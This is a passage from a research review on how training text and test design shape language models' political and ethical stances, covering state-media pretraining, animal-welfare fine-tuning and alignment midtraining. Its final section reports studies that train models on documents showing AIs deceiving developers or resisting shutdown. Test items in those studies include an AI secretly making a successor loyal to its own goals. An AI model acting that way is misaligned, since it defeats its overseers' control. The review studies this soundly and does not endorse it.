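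A fixed list of key points also misses any argument that isn't on it. If a model trained on news of a riot began to mention the cost of policing, and no key point covered cost, the researcher would see only that the listed arguments took up less space.

### Finding topics without a list

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, built their list from the models' own answers. They wrote 64 versions of a question about solutions to climate change. One version asked for a one-sentence description of the best concrete approach, and another replaced "best" with "most promising". They sampled 50 answers to each version from each of 29 models, for a total of 92,800.

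GPT-5-mini then extracted the key terms from every answer. It found 94% of the terms that the researchers had marked by hand in 195 answers. The whole set contained 95,568 different terms. The researchers used a program to group a random 12,000 of these by meaning, then corrected and named the groups themselves. The program then assigned each remaining term to the group containing the terms closest to it in meaning. This produced 48 topics, and a manual check found that 89% of the assignments were right.

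The result is a set of counts, such as the number of answers out of 50 in which one model mentions carbon pricing in response to one prompt. Comparing raw averages could be misleading, because models from the same family resemble one another and some prompts bring out certain topics more than others. Peter and colleagues therefore used a *binomial mixed model*. It treats each count as the number of successes in 50 trials and estimates the chance of success as follows:

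log-odds of a mention = baseline + effect of training or size + adjustment for model family + adjustment for prompt

The odds that an answer mentions a topic are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A topic in 20% of answers has odds of 0.25. If training adds 1 to the log-odds, the odds rise by a factor of 2.72, to 0.68, and the topic appears in 40% of answers.

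Effects on odds are easy to misread as effects on probability. Peter and colleagues describe an effect of 3.8 as making a topic about 45 times more likely to appear, but only the odds rise by that factor. A topic that was in 30% of answers would then appear in 95%, roughly a threefold increase.

They used the method to compare base models with post-trained ones, but it would work equally well for copies of one model trained on different text. The equation assumes that training has the same effect in every family, so it could miss a topic that becomes more common in some families and less common in others.

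These topic counts are weaker evidence of emphasis when the prompt asks for a recommendation. If a prompt asks for the best solution, an answer that names nuclear power both raises the subject and recommends it. Asking a model to describe the debate over climate policy would give better evidence, because the model could mention nuclear power without recommending it.

### Questionnaires and written answers

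Researchers have often measured stance by giving models questionnaires designed for people. A popular one, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the results depended heavily on the format. Ten of the 12 earlier studies it reviewed had used prompts that forced models to pick an option. Without such a prompt, the highest rate of usable answers among ten models was 76%, and three GPT models gave no usable answers. Nearly all of the unusable answers sampled included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and most gave arguments for both sides.

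Röttger and colleagues then had Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same propositions. Mistral switched from mostly agreeing in the questionnaire to mostly disagreeing in its written texts on 23 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 19. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition. The missing neutral option can't explain this, because the writing prompts also required a clear stance. Either the questionnaire encouraged agreement or the writing task encouraged disagreement, largely regardless of what the proposition was about.

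GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions when the researchers asked about each one in ten nearly identical ways, such as asking for its "view" instead of its "thoughts".

These were small or early models, but later research has found similar problems. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which used 88,110 responses, reports that measures of political bias are often unstable across prompts and that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias of some models. In *Framing the Narrative*, multiple-choice and written answers from seven open-weight models fell on the same side of an issue in only 70.6% of matched cases.

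A test can avoid some of these problems by using requests that people really make. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests from 1.77 million messages that people had sent to chatbots, and kept the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". The set has 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

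For their own tests, the researchers used 1,000 of the templates and sampled five answers to each prompt from eight models available in late 2024. Another model rated each answer from 1 (only positive about the issue) to 5 (only negative), or labelled it a refusal. This second model almost never confused a positive answer with a negative one, but it was less reliable at distinguishing "only positive" from "mostly positive".

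A model had a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral prompts received the same label. Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. Its default was neutral on 69 of these and positive or negative on the other 111.

Default stances also affected how well models followed instructions to take a side. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when the prompt called for them, and consistently negative texts on 197. The more often it was entirely positive about an issue by default, the less often it wrote an entirely negative text on request (a correlation of −0.65). Researchers could therefore measure how firm a stance is by how often the model fails to argue the opposite when asked, as well as by how often it expresses the stance by default.

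The scale in *IssueBench* depends on which aspects of an issue an answer highlights. An article that described only the dangers of rallies would score 5, even if it never concluded that a town should ban them. This suits studies of influence on readers, who may take such an article as an argument for a ban. But it mixes emphasis with stance, since a model that began to mention more dangers would appear to have changed sides. To separate the two, a researcher would also have to ask for an explicit recommendation.

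### Reversing the question

Some survey respondents agree with almost any proposition, a habit called *acquiescence*. If a model has the same habit, its answers to a questionnaire can look like a stance. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, addressed this by stating each proposition in two opposite ways. One proposition was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to stabilise the area than to destabilise it, and its reverse was that the commitment would do more to destabilise the area than to stabilise it.

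They scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, then changed the sign where necessary so that positive scores always favoured the United States and negative scores always favoured China. *Net bias* is the average of the two scores, and *swing* is half the difference between them. The invented answers below are to a proposition whose original version favours the United States:

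| | Answer to original | Answer to reverse | Reverse after sign change | Net bias | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a consistent position | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Has a position and tends to agree | +2 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The researchers tested 11 models on seven topics in English and Mandarin and collected 19,712 answers. Mistral Small agreed with propositions more than any other model, averaging +1.22 before any change of sign, but its net bias was only +0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen 3.6 Plus also often gave the same answer to both versions of a proposition, but its net bias was −0.73, in China's favour. A test with only one version of each proposition could not have reliably told these two models apart.

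Guey and colleagues use swing to measure acquiescence, but their figures probably understate it. Both models had a swing of 0.22, far below Mistral's average agreement of 1.22. Agreeing with the original version favours the United States on some topics and China on others, so much of the effect of acquiescence cancels out when swing is averaged across topics. Calculating swing separately for each topic would avoid this.

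Reversing a statement removes acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, only if that tendency is equally strong for both versions. If a model agrees more readily with one version because its phrasing is more familiar, the difference counts as net bias.

All 11 models favoured China more in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. When Guey and colleagues repeated the test in Portuguese, the shift was only 0.12 points, so most of the difference is specific to Mandarin. This is consistent with models having learned from Mandarin text that is more favourable to China, but the researchers did not test this by altering training text.

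### Politically loaded terms

The vocabulary of a proposition can also affect a model's verdict, and reversing the proposition leaves that vocabulary almost unchanged. *Framing the Narrative* tested ten models on ten political issues in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers wrote pairs of questions with the same meaning but with terms associated with opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They asked the models each question five times, both as multiple choice and as a request for a written answer.

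Answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used, in every model and both formats. Answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The difference was largest for Gaza and gun control, at more than 1 point each, and smallest for immigration, at 0.28.

Changing the terms often made an answer stronger or weaker without changing its side. It reversed the verdict in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and in 4.2% for the three closed ones:

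| | Multiple choice | Written answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. In the multiple-choice format, GPT-6 Luna reversed its verdict in 20.9% of pairs, while the other two closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did so in at most 0.9%. The reversal rate for written answers is also uncertain because it depends on which model scored them. The researchers used the median score from three of the ten tested models, but the rate for open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the scorer. The average movement towards one side varied much less between scorers.

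A term could change a model's verdict in at least two ways. "Illegal" draws attention to the breaking of a law, so a model may give that consideration more weight. The term may instead lead the model to imitate authors on one side. The study recorded verdicts but not the considerations behind them, so it can't distinguish these explanations. It also tested only post-trained models, so it can't show whether the sensitivity to wording came from pretraining.

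A comparison of a model before and after extra training should include questions worded in both sides' terms. If the added articles all refer to "illegal immigrants", they may change the model's answers to questions that contain this phrase but have little effect on its answers to questions about "undocumented migrants". A researcher who tested only one term would overestimate or underestimate the change in stance, depending on the term.

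### An experiment that first mistook vocabulary for stance

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, altered the training text to find out which features of writing about animal welfare most affect a model's stance. They prepared 1,000 pairs of passages, 100 pairs for each of ten features, with each passage about 140 characters long. Both passages in a pair described the same situation and were meant to differ in only one feature. In a pair about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, for instance, one passage referred to a "moral duty" and "cruelty", and the other to a "protocol" and "contamination risk". For each feature, they trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it.

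The first comparison of the copies used their *perplexity* on questions about animal welfare. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and equals *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4. Moral vocabulary and hedging (words such as "may" and "possibly") appeared to have strong effects, and the other eight features had none.

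However, the passages with these features also contained more words about animal welfare. When Brazilek and Dunn wrote new pairs in which both passages used almost the same animal-welfare terms, the differences in perplexity nearly vanished. The original training had made animal-welfare vocabulary easier to predict, which is at most a change in salience and not evidence that the models had moved towards either side.

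They then built a test in which vocabulary could not give the answer away. It has 50 items, each with a prompt and two possible completions. One completion reaches a conclusion that favours animals. The other acknowledges the same concern but reaches a different conclusion, for example by accepting a trade-off or leaving the matter to individual choice. An invented pair about hens might read:

- "The hens suffer in these cages, so the farm should replace them."
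- "Although the hens suffer in these cages, the farm can reasonably keep them."

To measure vocabulary overlap, the researchers divided the number of animal-welfare terms that appear in both completions by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.94, where 1 means identical terms. They also calculated each completion's average log-probability per token, which adjusts for length, and subtracted the second completion's average from the first's. The difference is the *preference score*, which is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to the pro-animal conclusion.

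They tested two base models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B (7 billion), and repeated the training five times for each set of passages with different random seeds. The table gives the difference in preference score between copies trained with and without each feature. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Feature of the training passages | Llama, 1 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
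|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluative claims ("admirable") | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present instead of distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

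The tenth feature, writing in the first person, had no significant effect on either model. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models pick up a position from text that asserts it, but not from hedged or purely descriptive text. If they are right, an ordinary news report about a rally should affect a model's verdicts less than an editorial.

The evidence is stronger for the smaller model. Five of its seven positive effects were weaker in Mistral, and only three of Mistral's six significant effects (severe harm, present tense and concrete detail) would survive a standard correction for testing ten features. Certainty and hedging are nearly the same contrast between confident and tentative claims, but in Mistral the effect of certainty almost disappeared while the effect of hedging remained. This suggests that the results depend partly on the particular passages used, which repeating the training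 with new random seeds does not test.

Before any extra training, Llama and Mistral each preferred the pro-animal completion in 48 of the 50 items, with average preference scores of 0.774 and 0.594 respectively. Training could therefore raise that count by at most two for each model, and the differences in the table mostly reflect how strongly the models preferred a side they already favoured.

In Llama, most of the training weakened that preference. Passages that expressed certainty lowered the score to 0.688 and passages that expressed uncertainty lowered it to 0.496, so the "effect" of certainty is mainly that it lowered the score less. Only moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm raised the score above its starting point. Mistral's scores mostly stayed at or slightly above their starting points.

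Style could also explain the results. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal completions tended to be more declarative and the others more concessive, as in the invented pair about hens. Training on confident statements could make other confident statements more probable, whatever their conclusion. If it raised the average log-probability of declarative completions by 0.10 and lowered that of concessive ones by 0.09, the preference score would rise by 0.19, about the size of the certainty effect in Llama, without any change in the model's stance on animals.

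The passages make this explanation plausible. In the ventilation-shaft example, the confident passage says sensors have confirmed that an animal is present, and the uncertain one says they may have detected one. Neither takes a position on how people should treat animals, so the model has no position to learn from them. The moral-vocabulary passages do take one, so their effect is harder to attribute to style alone.

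The remedy resembles Guey and colleagues' reversed propositions. In half of the items, the conclusion against the animals could be declarative and the one in their favour concessive. A change in which style the model prefers would then raise the preference score on one half and lower it on the other, while a change of stance would move both halves in the same direction.

The experiment's small scale also limits what we can conclude about pretraining. Each copy was trained on only about 14,000 characters, roughly the length of a long magazine article, using a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The passages also came last and with no other text mixed in, unlike in a pretraining corpus.

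Finally, the test measures stance, not emphasis. Both completions in an item raise the same considerations by design, so the preference score can't show whether training on moral vocabulary made the models mention cruelty more often. To find out, the researchers would have to have the same trained models write their own answers, then count the arguments in them.

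## Training on political text

Brazilek and Dunn trained each copy of their models on roughly one magazine article's worth of text. Far more political writing is available, and several groups of researchers have trained models on it to see whether the models adopt its positions. Some of the models' verdicts did change, so the training affected more than emphasis. But most of these researchers measured only how favourable or how left-wing an answer was, which depends on both emphasis and stance.

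### Early experiments with partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two small early models, GPT-2 (which continues text) and RoBERTa (which fills in blanks), on six corpora of similar size. Each corpus contained left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral text from either news outlets or the discussion site Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, which produces a social score and an economic score, each between −10 and +10.

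The scores generally moved towards the politics of the training text. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most changes were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news moved it by 0.64. Reddit text may have had a larger effect because Reddit users state their verdicts more often than journalists do, but the two kinds of text also differ in many other ways.

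The researchers scored RoBERTa by having it fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and comparing the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree", which measures its verdicts but not its reasons. For GPT-2, they used a program that classified its written replies. One statement said that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. Before any extra training, GPT-2 replied with a remark about the diversity of women entrepreneurs, which raises a consideration without giving a verdict. Because GPT-2's answers were so loose and the questionnaire's results depend heavily on its format, the experiment is best treated as early evidence that partisan text can move a model's scores.

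### Training on scripted Chinese news

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues studied text that a government wrote to influence opinion. Newspapers in China publish some articles from scripts supplied by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or other central bodies. In a sample of about a million articles from 46 newspapers between 2012 and 2022, the researchers identified 5.6% as probably scripted.

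In the third of the paper's six studies, they continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese text. They trained three copies on different corpora:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from the same newspapers, which the state also controls, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general Chinese web pages, matched by length only, from which they had removed pages that overlapped with state-coordinated text

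The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They then post-trained every saved version and the original model on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. This taught the models to answer questions but did not remove the effect of the Chinese text. However, *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a post-trained model that kept writing balanced text when researchers pushed its internal activity in a partisan direction.

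The test had 144 questions about China. Of these, 84 were about institutions such as courts and local elections, 45 about five leaders from Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping, and 15 about the country or its political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared a trained copy's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the subject. A copy's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it won, so a rate of 50% means no difference from the original model.

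After only 6,400 scripted examples (at most 3.3 million tokens), the win rate for questions in Chinese was nearly 80%. The unscripted news and the web pages also raised it above 50%, but by less. The results were similar when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and when they trained fewer parameters. The effect was weaker when they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese.

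A general habit of agreeing can't explain the result. About 100 of the 144 questions call for a yes or a no, and "yes" is the favourable answer to roughly two-thirds of those (for example, whether Chinese courts are trustworthy), so training that made a model say "yes" more often would have raised its win rate. But it would also have changed the answers to the equivalent questions the researchers asked about five other countries, including the United States and Russia, and those answers changed much less.

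The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. It was smaller in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, which share few or no tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers also became somewhat more favourable. This pattern suggests that much of what the model learned was tied to particular Chinese words and phrases, because a general position on China might be expected to change answers by a similar amount in every language. But models also transfer ordinary facts imperfectly between languages, so the pattern doesn't prove that the change was superficial.

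The researchers caution that the Chinese text came late in training, so the experiment probably overstates the effect the same amount of text would have in a commercial model's corpus.

### What the choice of topics can explain

The subjects, dates and lengths of the scripted articles can't fully explain why they made the model more favourable. If the only reason were that scripted news covers flattering subjects, such as economic growth, more often than awkward ones, such as corruption, then unscripted articles with the same mix of subjects should have had the same effect. Their effect was smaller.

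This makes the result hard to explain as a model's equivalent of agenda-setting, in which coverage changes only which issues come up. Emphasis within an issue could still explain it, because the matching was coarse. The researchers sorted articles into broad groups such as "local politics" or "business and finance", and they acknowledge that matched articles may not discuss the same themes. Within local politics, a scripted article might describe officials visiting a village while its unscripted match describes a land dispute.

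Even texts perfectly matched by subject can differ in emphasis. One article about an election might stress that the vote was orderly, while another about the same election stresses that candidates need approval from the authorities. The articles can also make different claims about whether the election was fair. Training on one or the other could therefore change a model's emphasis, its beliefs or both.

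Scripted news may also be easier to learn. Waight and colleagues suggest that institutions influence models most when they phrase their key ideas consistently. If so, the copy trained on scripted news could have learned its message more thoroughly than the copy trained on unscripted news, even if both kinds of news were equally favourable to the government.

The comparison with general web pages is less controlled, because web pages differ from news articles in subject and style. It is mainly useful for showing that some of the effect came from training on Chinese text of any kind. The original model had seen so little Chinese that further training may have changed many features of its answers, including fluency.

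### Verdicts and reasons in two sets of answers

The paper and its supplement include the four models' answers to three of the questions. The trained copies' answers come from the end of their training. The table gives shortened answers to two of these questions.

| Extra training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes. The central government holds power. | To a certain extent. They follow the law, with monitoring of results. |
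| Scripted news | No. China's socialist system is a form of democracy. | Yes. There is strict oversight, punishment for misconduct and democratic reform. |
| Unscripted news | No. The system is a hybrid that separates party and government. | Yes, but the government may influence results and must approve candidates. |
| Web pages | Yes. The Communist Party leads the government. | Yes. There are several parties, voting is free and the results are public. |

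The scripted copy reverses the original model's verdict on autocracy. The original's answer begins "China is an autocratic country", while the scripted copy's ends "China is a democratic country". On local elections, all four models are broadly favourable but give very different reasons, and the unscripted copy even lists defects that the original leaves out. The election answers fit the hypothesis, under which reversals like the one on autocracy should be rare.

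The reversal may depend on how "democracy" is defined. The original model's answer is based on the concentration of power. The scripted copy's answer is based on a different standard, that the socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy", and doesn't deny that power is concentrated. Someone who accepts that standard could agree with every fact in the original answer and still say that China is not an autocracy.

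On that reading, the training changed which features of a political system the model used to apply the word, and this changed its conclusion. This kind of framing can also change people's conclusions, as when stories about public order turn a resident against a rally permit. The training changed more than emphasis, because a person who asked the question would receive the opposite answer.

Definitions probably don't explain all of the differences. The claim that the system fully reflects democracy is also an evaluation, which the original model's answers might contradict even under the new definition. The unscripted copy's statement that party and government are separate is hard to reconcile with the web copy's statement that the party leads the government. Their answers seem to conflict on how China is governed as well as on what to call it.

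Replacing the disputed word with a description would show how much of the disagreement is about definitions. None of the 144 questions does this, but a dozen ask whether China fits labels such as "democracy", "dictatorship" or "totalitarian country". Consistent answers to these would establish a model's stance, but one printed answer from each model is not enough to do so.

### Why favourability doesn't separate emphasis from stance

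A judge choosing the more favourable of two answers can have several reasons for the choice, but each choice counts as one win whatever the reason. The scripted copy's answer about autocracy is more favourable than the original model's because it reaches a different verdict. Its answer about local elections is more favourable mainly because it adds points about oversight and reform.

The win rate that Waight and colleagues report could reflect a large change of stance or none. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions before and after training, and that the judge picks at random when two answers are equally favourable to China. If training reverses 60 verdicts in China's favour and leaves the other 40 answers unchanged, the trained model wins those 60 comparisons and about half of the other 40, for a win rate of about 80%. The win rate would be the same if training reversed no verdicts but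 added a favourable sentence about economic growth to 60 answers.

The win rate also doesn't measure how much more favourable an answer became, since an answer can win a comparison by adding one compliment as easily as by reversing its verdict. The researchers partly addressed this by having GPT-4o rate each answer separately as positive or not about its subject. Scripted news again had the largest effect, but this rating, like the one in *IssueBench*, still mixes emphasis with stance.

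A researcher could separate changes in emphasis from changes in conclusion without a new experiment. For the roughly 100 yes-or-no questions, they could count the verdicts in the existing answers, label the leading consideration in each one, and apply Kitagawa's formula. If the win rate stayed near 80% among pairs of answers with the same verdict, most of the effect would be emphasis.

### Signs of the same effect in commercial models

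In their other five studies, Waight and colleagues looked for evidence that state media has already influenced commercial models, whose training text is secret. They began with CulturaX, the open corpus that supplied the web pages in their experiment. Of its roughly 189 million Chinese documents, 1.64% shared long word sequences with scripted news or articles from a propaganda app. Among documents that mentioned a given political leader or institution, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere on the web.

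The second study tested whether commercial models had memorised such text. The researchers gave five models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. Each model completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word.

In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers so that both were in one language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions. Claude and GPT models showed the same difference when another model judged the answers, and the difference was greater in larger models. The fifth study also found it in answers to questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist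 Party.

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to those in power, relative to their answers in English.

These comparisons between languages are consistent with an effect of training text, but they don't isolate it. Post-training can also differ between languages, and a question in Chinese may lead a model to imitate an author from mainland China. The researchers accept that each has other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on all six studies together.

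The researchers have since repeated several of the studies on newer models. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports in *state media llm* that the newer models complete state-media phrases much more often than the older ones. Messing also reports that the less free a country's press was, the more using the local language shifted answers in the government's favour, with a correlation of −0.89.

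The new figures aren't fully comparable with the old ones, because the researchers now leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. The original studies kept refusals in the comparison, where they usually lost. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows why a gap between languages is a poor measure of stance. Its answers to Chinese questions won only 59% of the comparisons with its own English answers. But when *Cross-Model Audit* compared models with one another, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. A model with a firm stance gives similar answers in every language, so testing only for differences between languages will tend to miss that stance.

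### Stances in corpora and in models

Ordinary political text rarely separates topics from positions. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared Russian and Ukrainian state media. In English, the Russian outlets covered international affairs broadly while the Ukrainian ones concentrated on Ukraine, and the two sides took opposite positions on Crimea. A model trained on either set of articles would learn from it both what to discuss and which side to take.

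Ceron and colleagues found a similar mixture in the training corpora of open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by between about 1.7 and 6.3 to one. Both kinds of document covered many of the same topics, including climate protection and relations with China. But minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing were more prominent in left-leaning documents, while taxation, Christianity and gun laws were more prominent in right-leaning ones. Part of this difference may come from the method, since the classifier was instructed to take into account which aspects a text emphasised or omitted.

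The correlation of 0.88 between corpora and models rests on a separate measure of stance. For each policy issue, such as expanding the welfare state, Ceron and colleagues calculated

corpus stance = (documents in favour − documents against) ÷ (documents in favour + documents against)

A corpus with 70 documents in favour of a policy and 30 against would score +0.4, and so would one with 7,000 and 3,000. The score doesn't depend on how much attention an issue receives, so it measures position better than a count of topics would.

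The researchers compared these scores with the models' answers on eight issues, so each correlation is calculated from only eight data points. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.98) and 0.66 for Pythia (−0.09 to 0.93). Pythia's interval includes zero, so its data are compatible with no relationship. Five of the seven comparisons involve versions of OLMo 3, so the average depends heavily on that model family.

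Adding more issues would narrow these intervals but wouldn't show how the stances arose. A model might support the welfare state because its corpus contains many sentences that endorse it. Or it might have learned to mention child poverty and housing costs when asked about welfare, and these considerations lead it to support the policy. A third possibility is that the developers' later training favours positions that also happen to be common on the web. All three explanations would put the model at the same point on the graph.

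To find out whether the documents cause the stance, a researcher would have to change them and retrain the model. Removing half of the documents that favour the welfare state, while keeping the mix of topics the same, would test this directly.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* reports an experiment on copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, trained on matched political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by models from the AI company xAI. Simulated users with different politics debated the original model and each copy, and the researchers recorded how often the model ended up adopting the user's position. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were relatively more receptive to left-wing users, while the Grokipedia copy was relatively more receptive to right-wing users, especially those on the radical right.

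This result and the reversed answer on autocracy both concern the side a model ends up taking, so they count against the idea that political text changes only emphasis. Emphasis may still change more than conclusions do, since none of these researchers measured both in the same answers. Matched articles can still contain different facts and cite different sources, so the Grokipedia copy may have started to raise right-wing considerations before any user mentioned them. A simple way to check would be to count the arguments in its opening replies, before the user had tried to persuade it.

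## Training on text about values, AI systems and false facts

Waight and colleagues trained models on existing news articles, so their sets of text could differ in facts, emphasis and position at the same time. Researchers who generate their own training documents have more control over these differences. Several groups have used language models to write thousands of documents about animal welfare, false facts or how AI systems behave, and then trained other models on them.

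### Stories of good and bad AI

Novels, news stories and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or resist a shutdown. A model that learns from such text how AI systems behave might behave the same way when a prompt says that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They compared four versions of the training text:

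- unfiltered web text
- filtered text, in which they replaced the 9.3% of pretraining documents that a blocklist flagged, mostly for discussing AI
- unfiltered text plus "positive" documents, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want
- unfiltered text plus "negative" documents, in which an AI facing a similar choice acts against its developers' wishes

The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens and took many forms, including news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots.

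The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, and each action came first in half of them. The misalignment score is the share of answers that choose the bad action, so a model that guesses would score 50%.

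The researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. They had generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered plus positive documents | 9% | 6% |
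| Unfiltered plus negative documents | 51% | 40% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions that no document covered. The negative documents raised the score slightly, and only on the questions they matched.

Scores of 45% and 51% are too close to guessing to show a preference for either action. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour one position in the list, whatever the action, and averaging over both orders moves such a model's score towards 50%. Adding the negative documents late did produce a clear preference for bad actions. The score was 67% when they were added only during midtraining and 74% when they were added after it, although both versions used about a tenth as much negative text. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

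### Mentioning misbehaviour or portraying it as normal

On this test, a document's effect depends on which action the AI in it takes, and mentioning misbehaviour is not enough to cause it. The positive and negative documents describe similar situations, and both explain why the AI rejected the other action. The positive documents therefore mention misbehaviour often, yet adding them lowered the misbehaviour score from 45% to 9%. The filtered model can't show whether mentions alone are enough, because filtering removed the mentions and the portrayals together.

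It is less clear whether a document has to present that action as typical, for example by claiming that AI systems generally refuse to deceive their developers, or whether describing one AI that refused is enough. Tice and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of document. With about 2,800 documents for each question, a model could learn what is typical from individual cases alone.

The researchers also tried stories with general portrayals of good AI, including classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion. These lowered the score far less than documents about the situations in the test did. This may be because the stories were less similar to the questions, or because most of their text was about plot and scenery.

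Mentions may matter more in tasks unlike the documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same positive or negative documents. They then trained these copies and an untreated one to reason, without any safety training. On the original two-option questions, the positive copy still did best and the negative copy worst, but the gaps were smaller. In five of seven chat tests, the positive and negative copies behaved about equally well, and in all seven both did at least as well as the untreated copy.

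OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made AI alignment more salient. If so, a model that has read a lot about AI misbehaviour is more likely to recognise an opportunity to misbehave and decline it, even if the AI systems in its training text misbehaved. The training would then have changed the model's conduct by changing what it emphasises. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not count how often each copy raised considerations about alignment.

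The two-option questions can't test this explanation because they list both actions, often with a reason for each, so a model doesn't have to bring up anything itself. The score measures which action the model chooses. But Tice and colleagues describe it as a measure of how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. The documents may therefore have changed the model's predictions about AI systems in general, and the model may then have answered as it predicts an AI would.

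### Documents about animal welfare

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand documents about animal welfare. Another model wrote the documents from a template that combined randomly chosen institutions, subjects, document types and styles of reasoning. The documents presented attention to animal welfare as something competent institutions practise and benefit from, but never said that people or AI systems ought to care about animals.

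Training on any set of reports might change how a model answers, so the researchers trained a control model on documents about urban density. They chose this subject because it is politically similar to animal welfare, and they generated the documents in the same way. On the ANIMA benchmark, the animal-welfare model scored 55.7% and the control model scored 44.8%.

The 11-point gap is probably not due to chance in sampling the answers, but the documents' subject may not explain all of it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three different models write animal-welfare documents from the same template, and the resulting scores were 46.7%, 38.4% and 37.3%. Differences in how the documents were written therefore changed the score by up to 9 points, even though the subject was the same.

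ANIMA has 26 questions on matters such as farming, wildlife and city planning. A language model marks each answer as a pass or a fail on up to 13 criteria, and the score is the average. Some criteria reward raising the subject of animal welfare, such as by mentioning large-scale harm to animals when the question does not. Others reward favouring animals, for example by recommending realistic ways to reduce harm.

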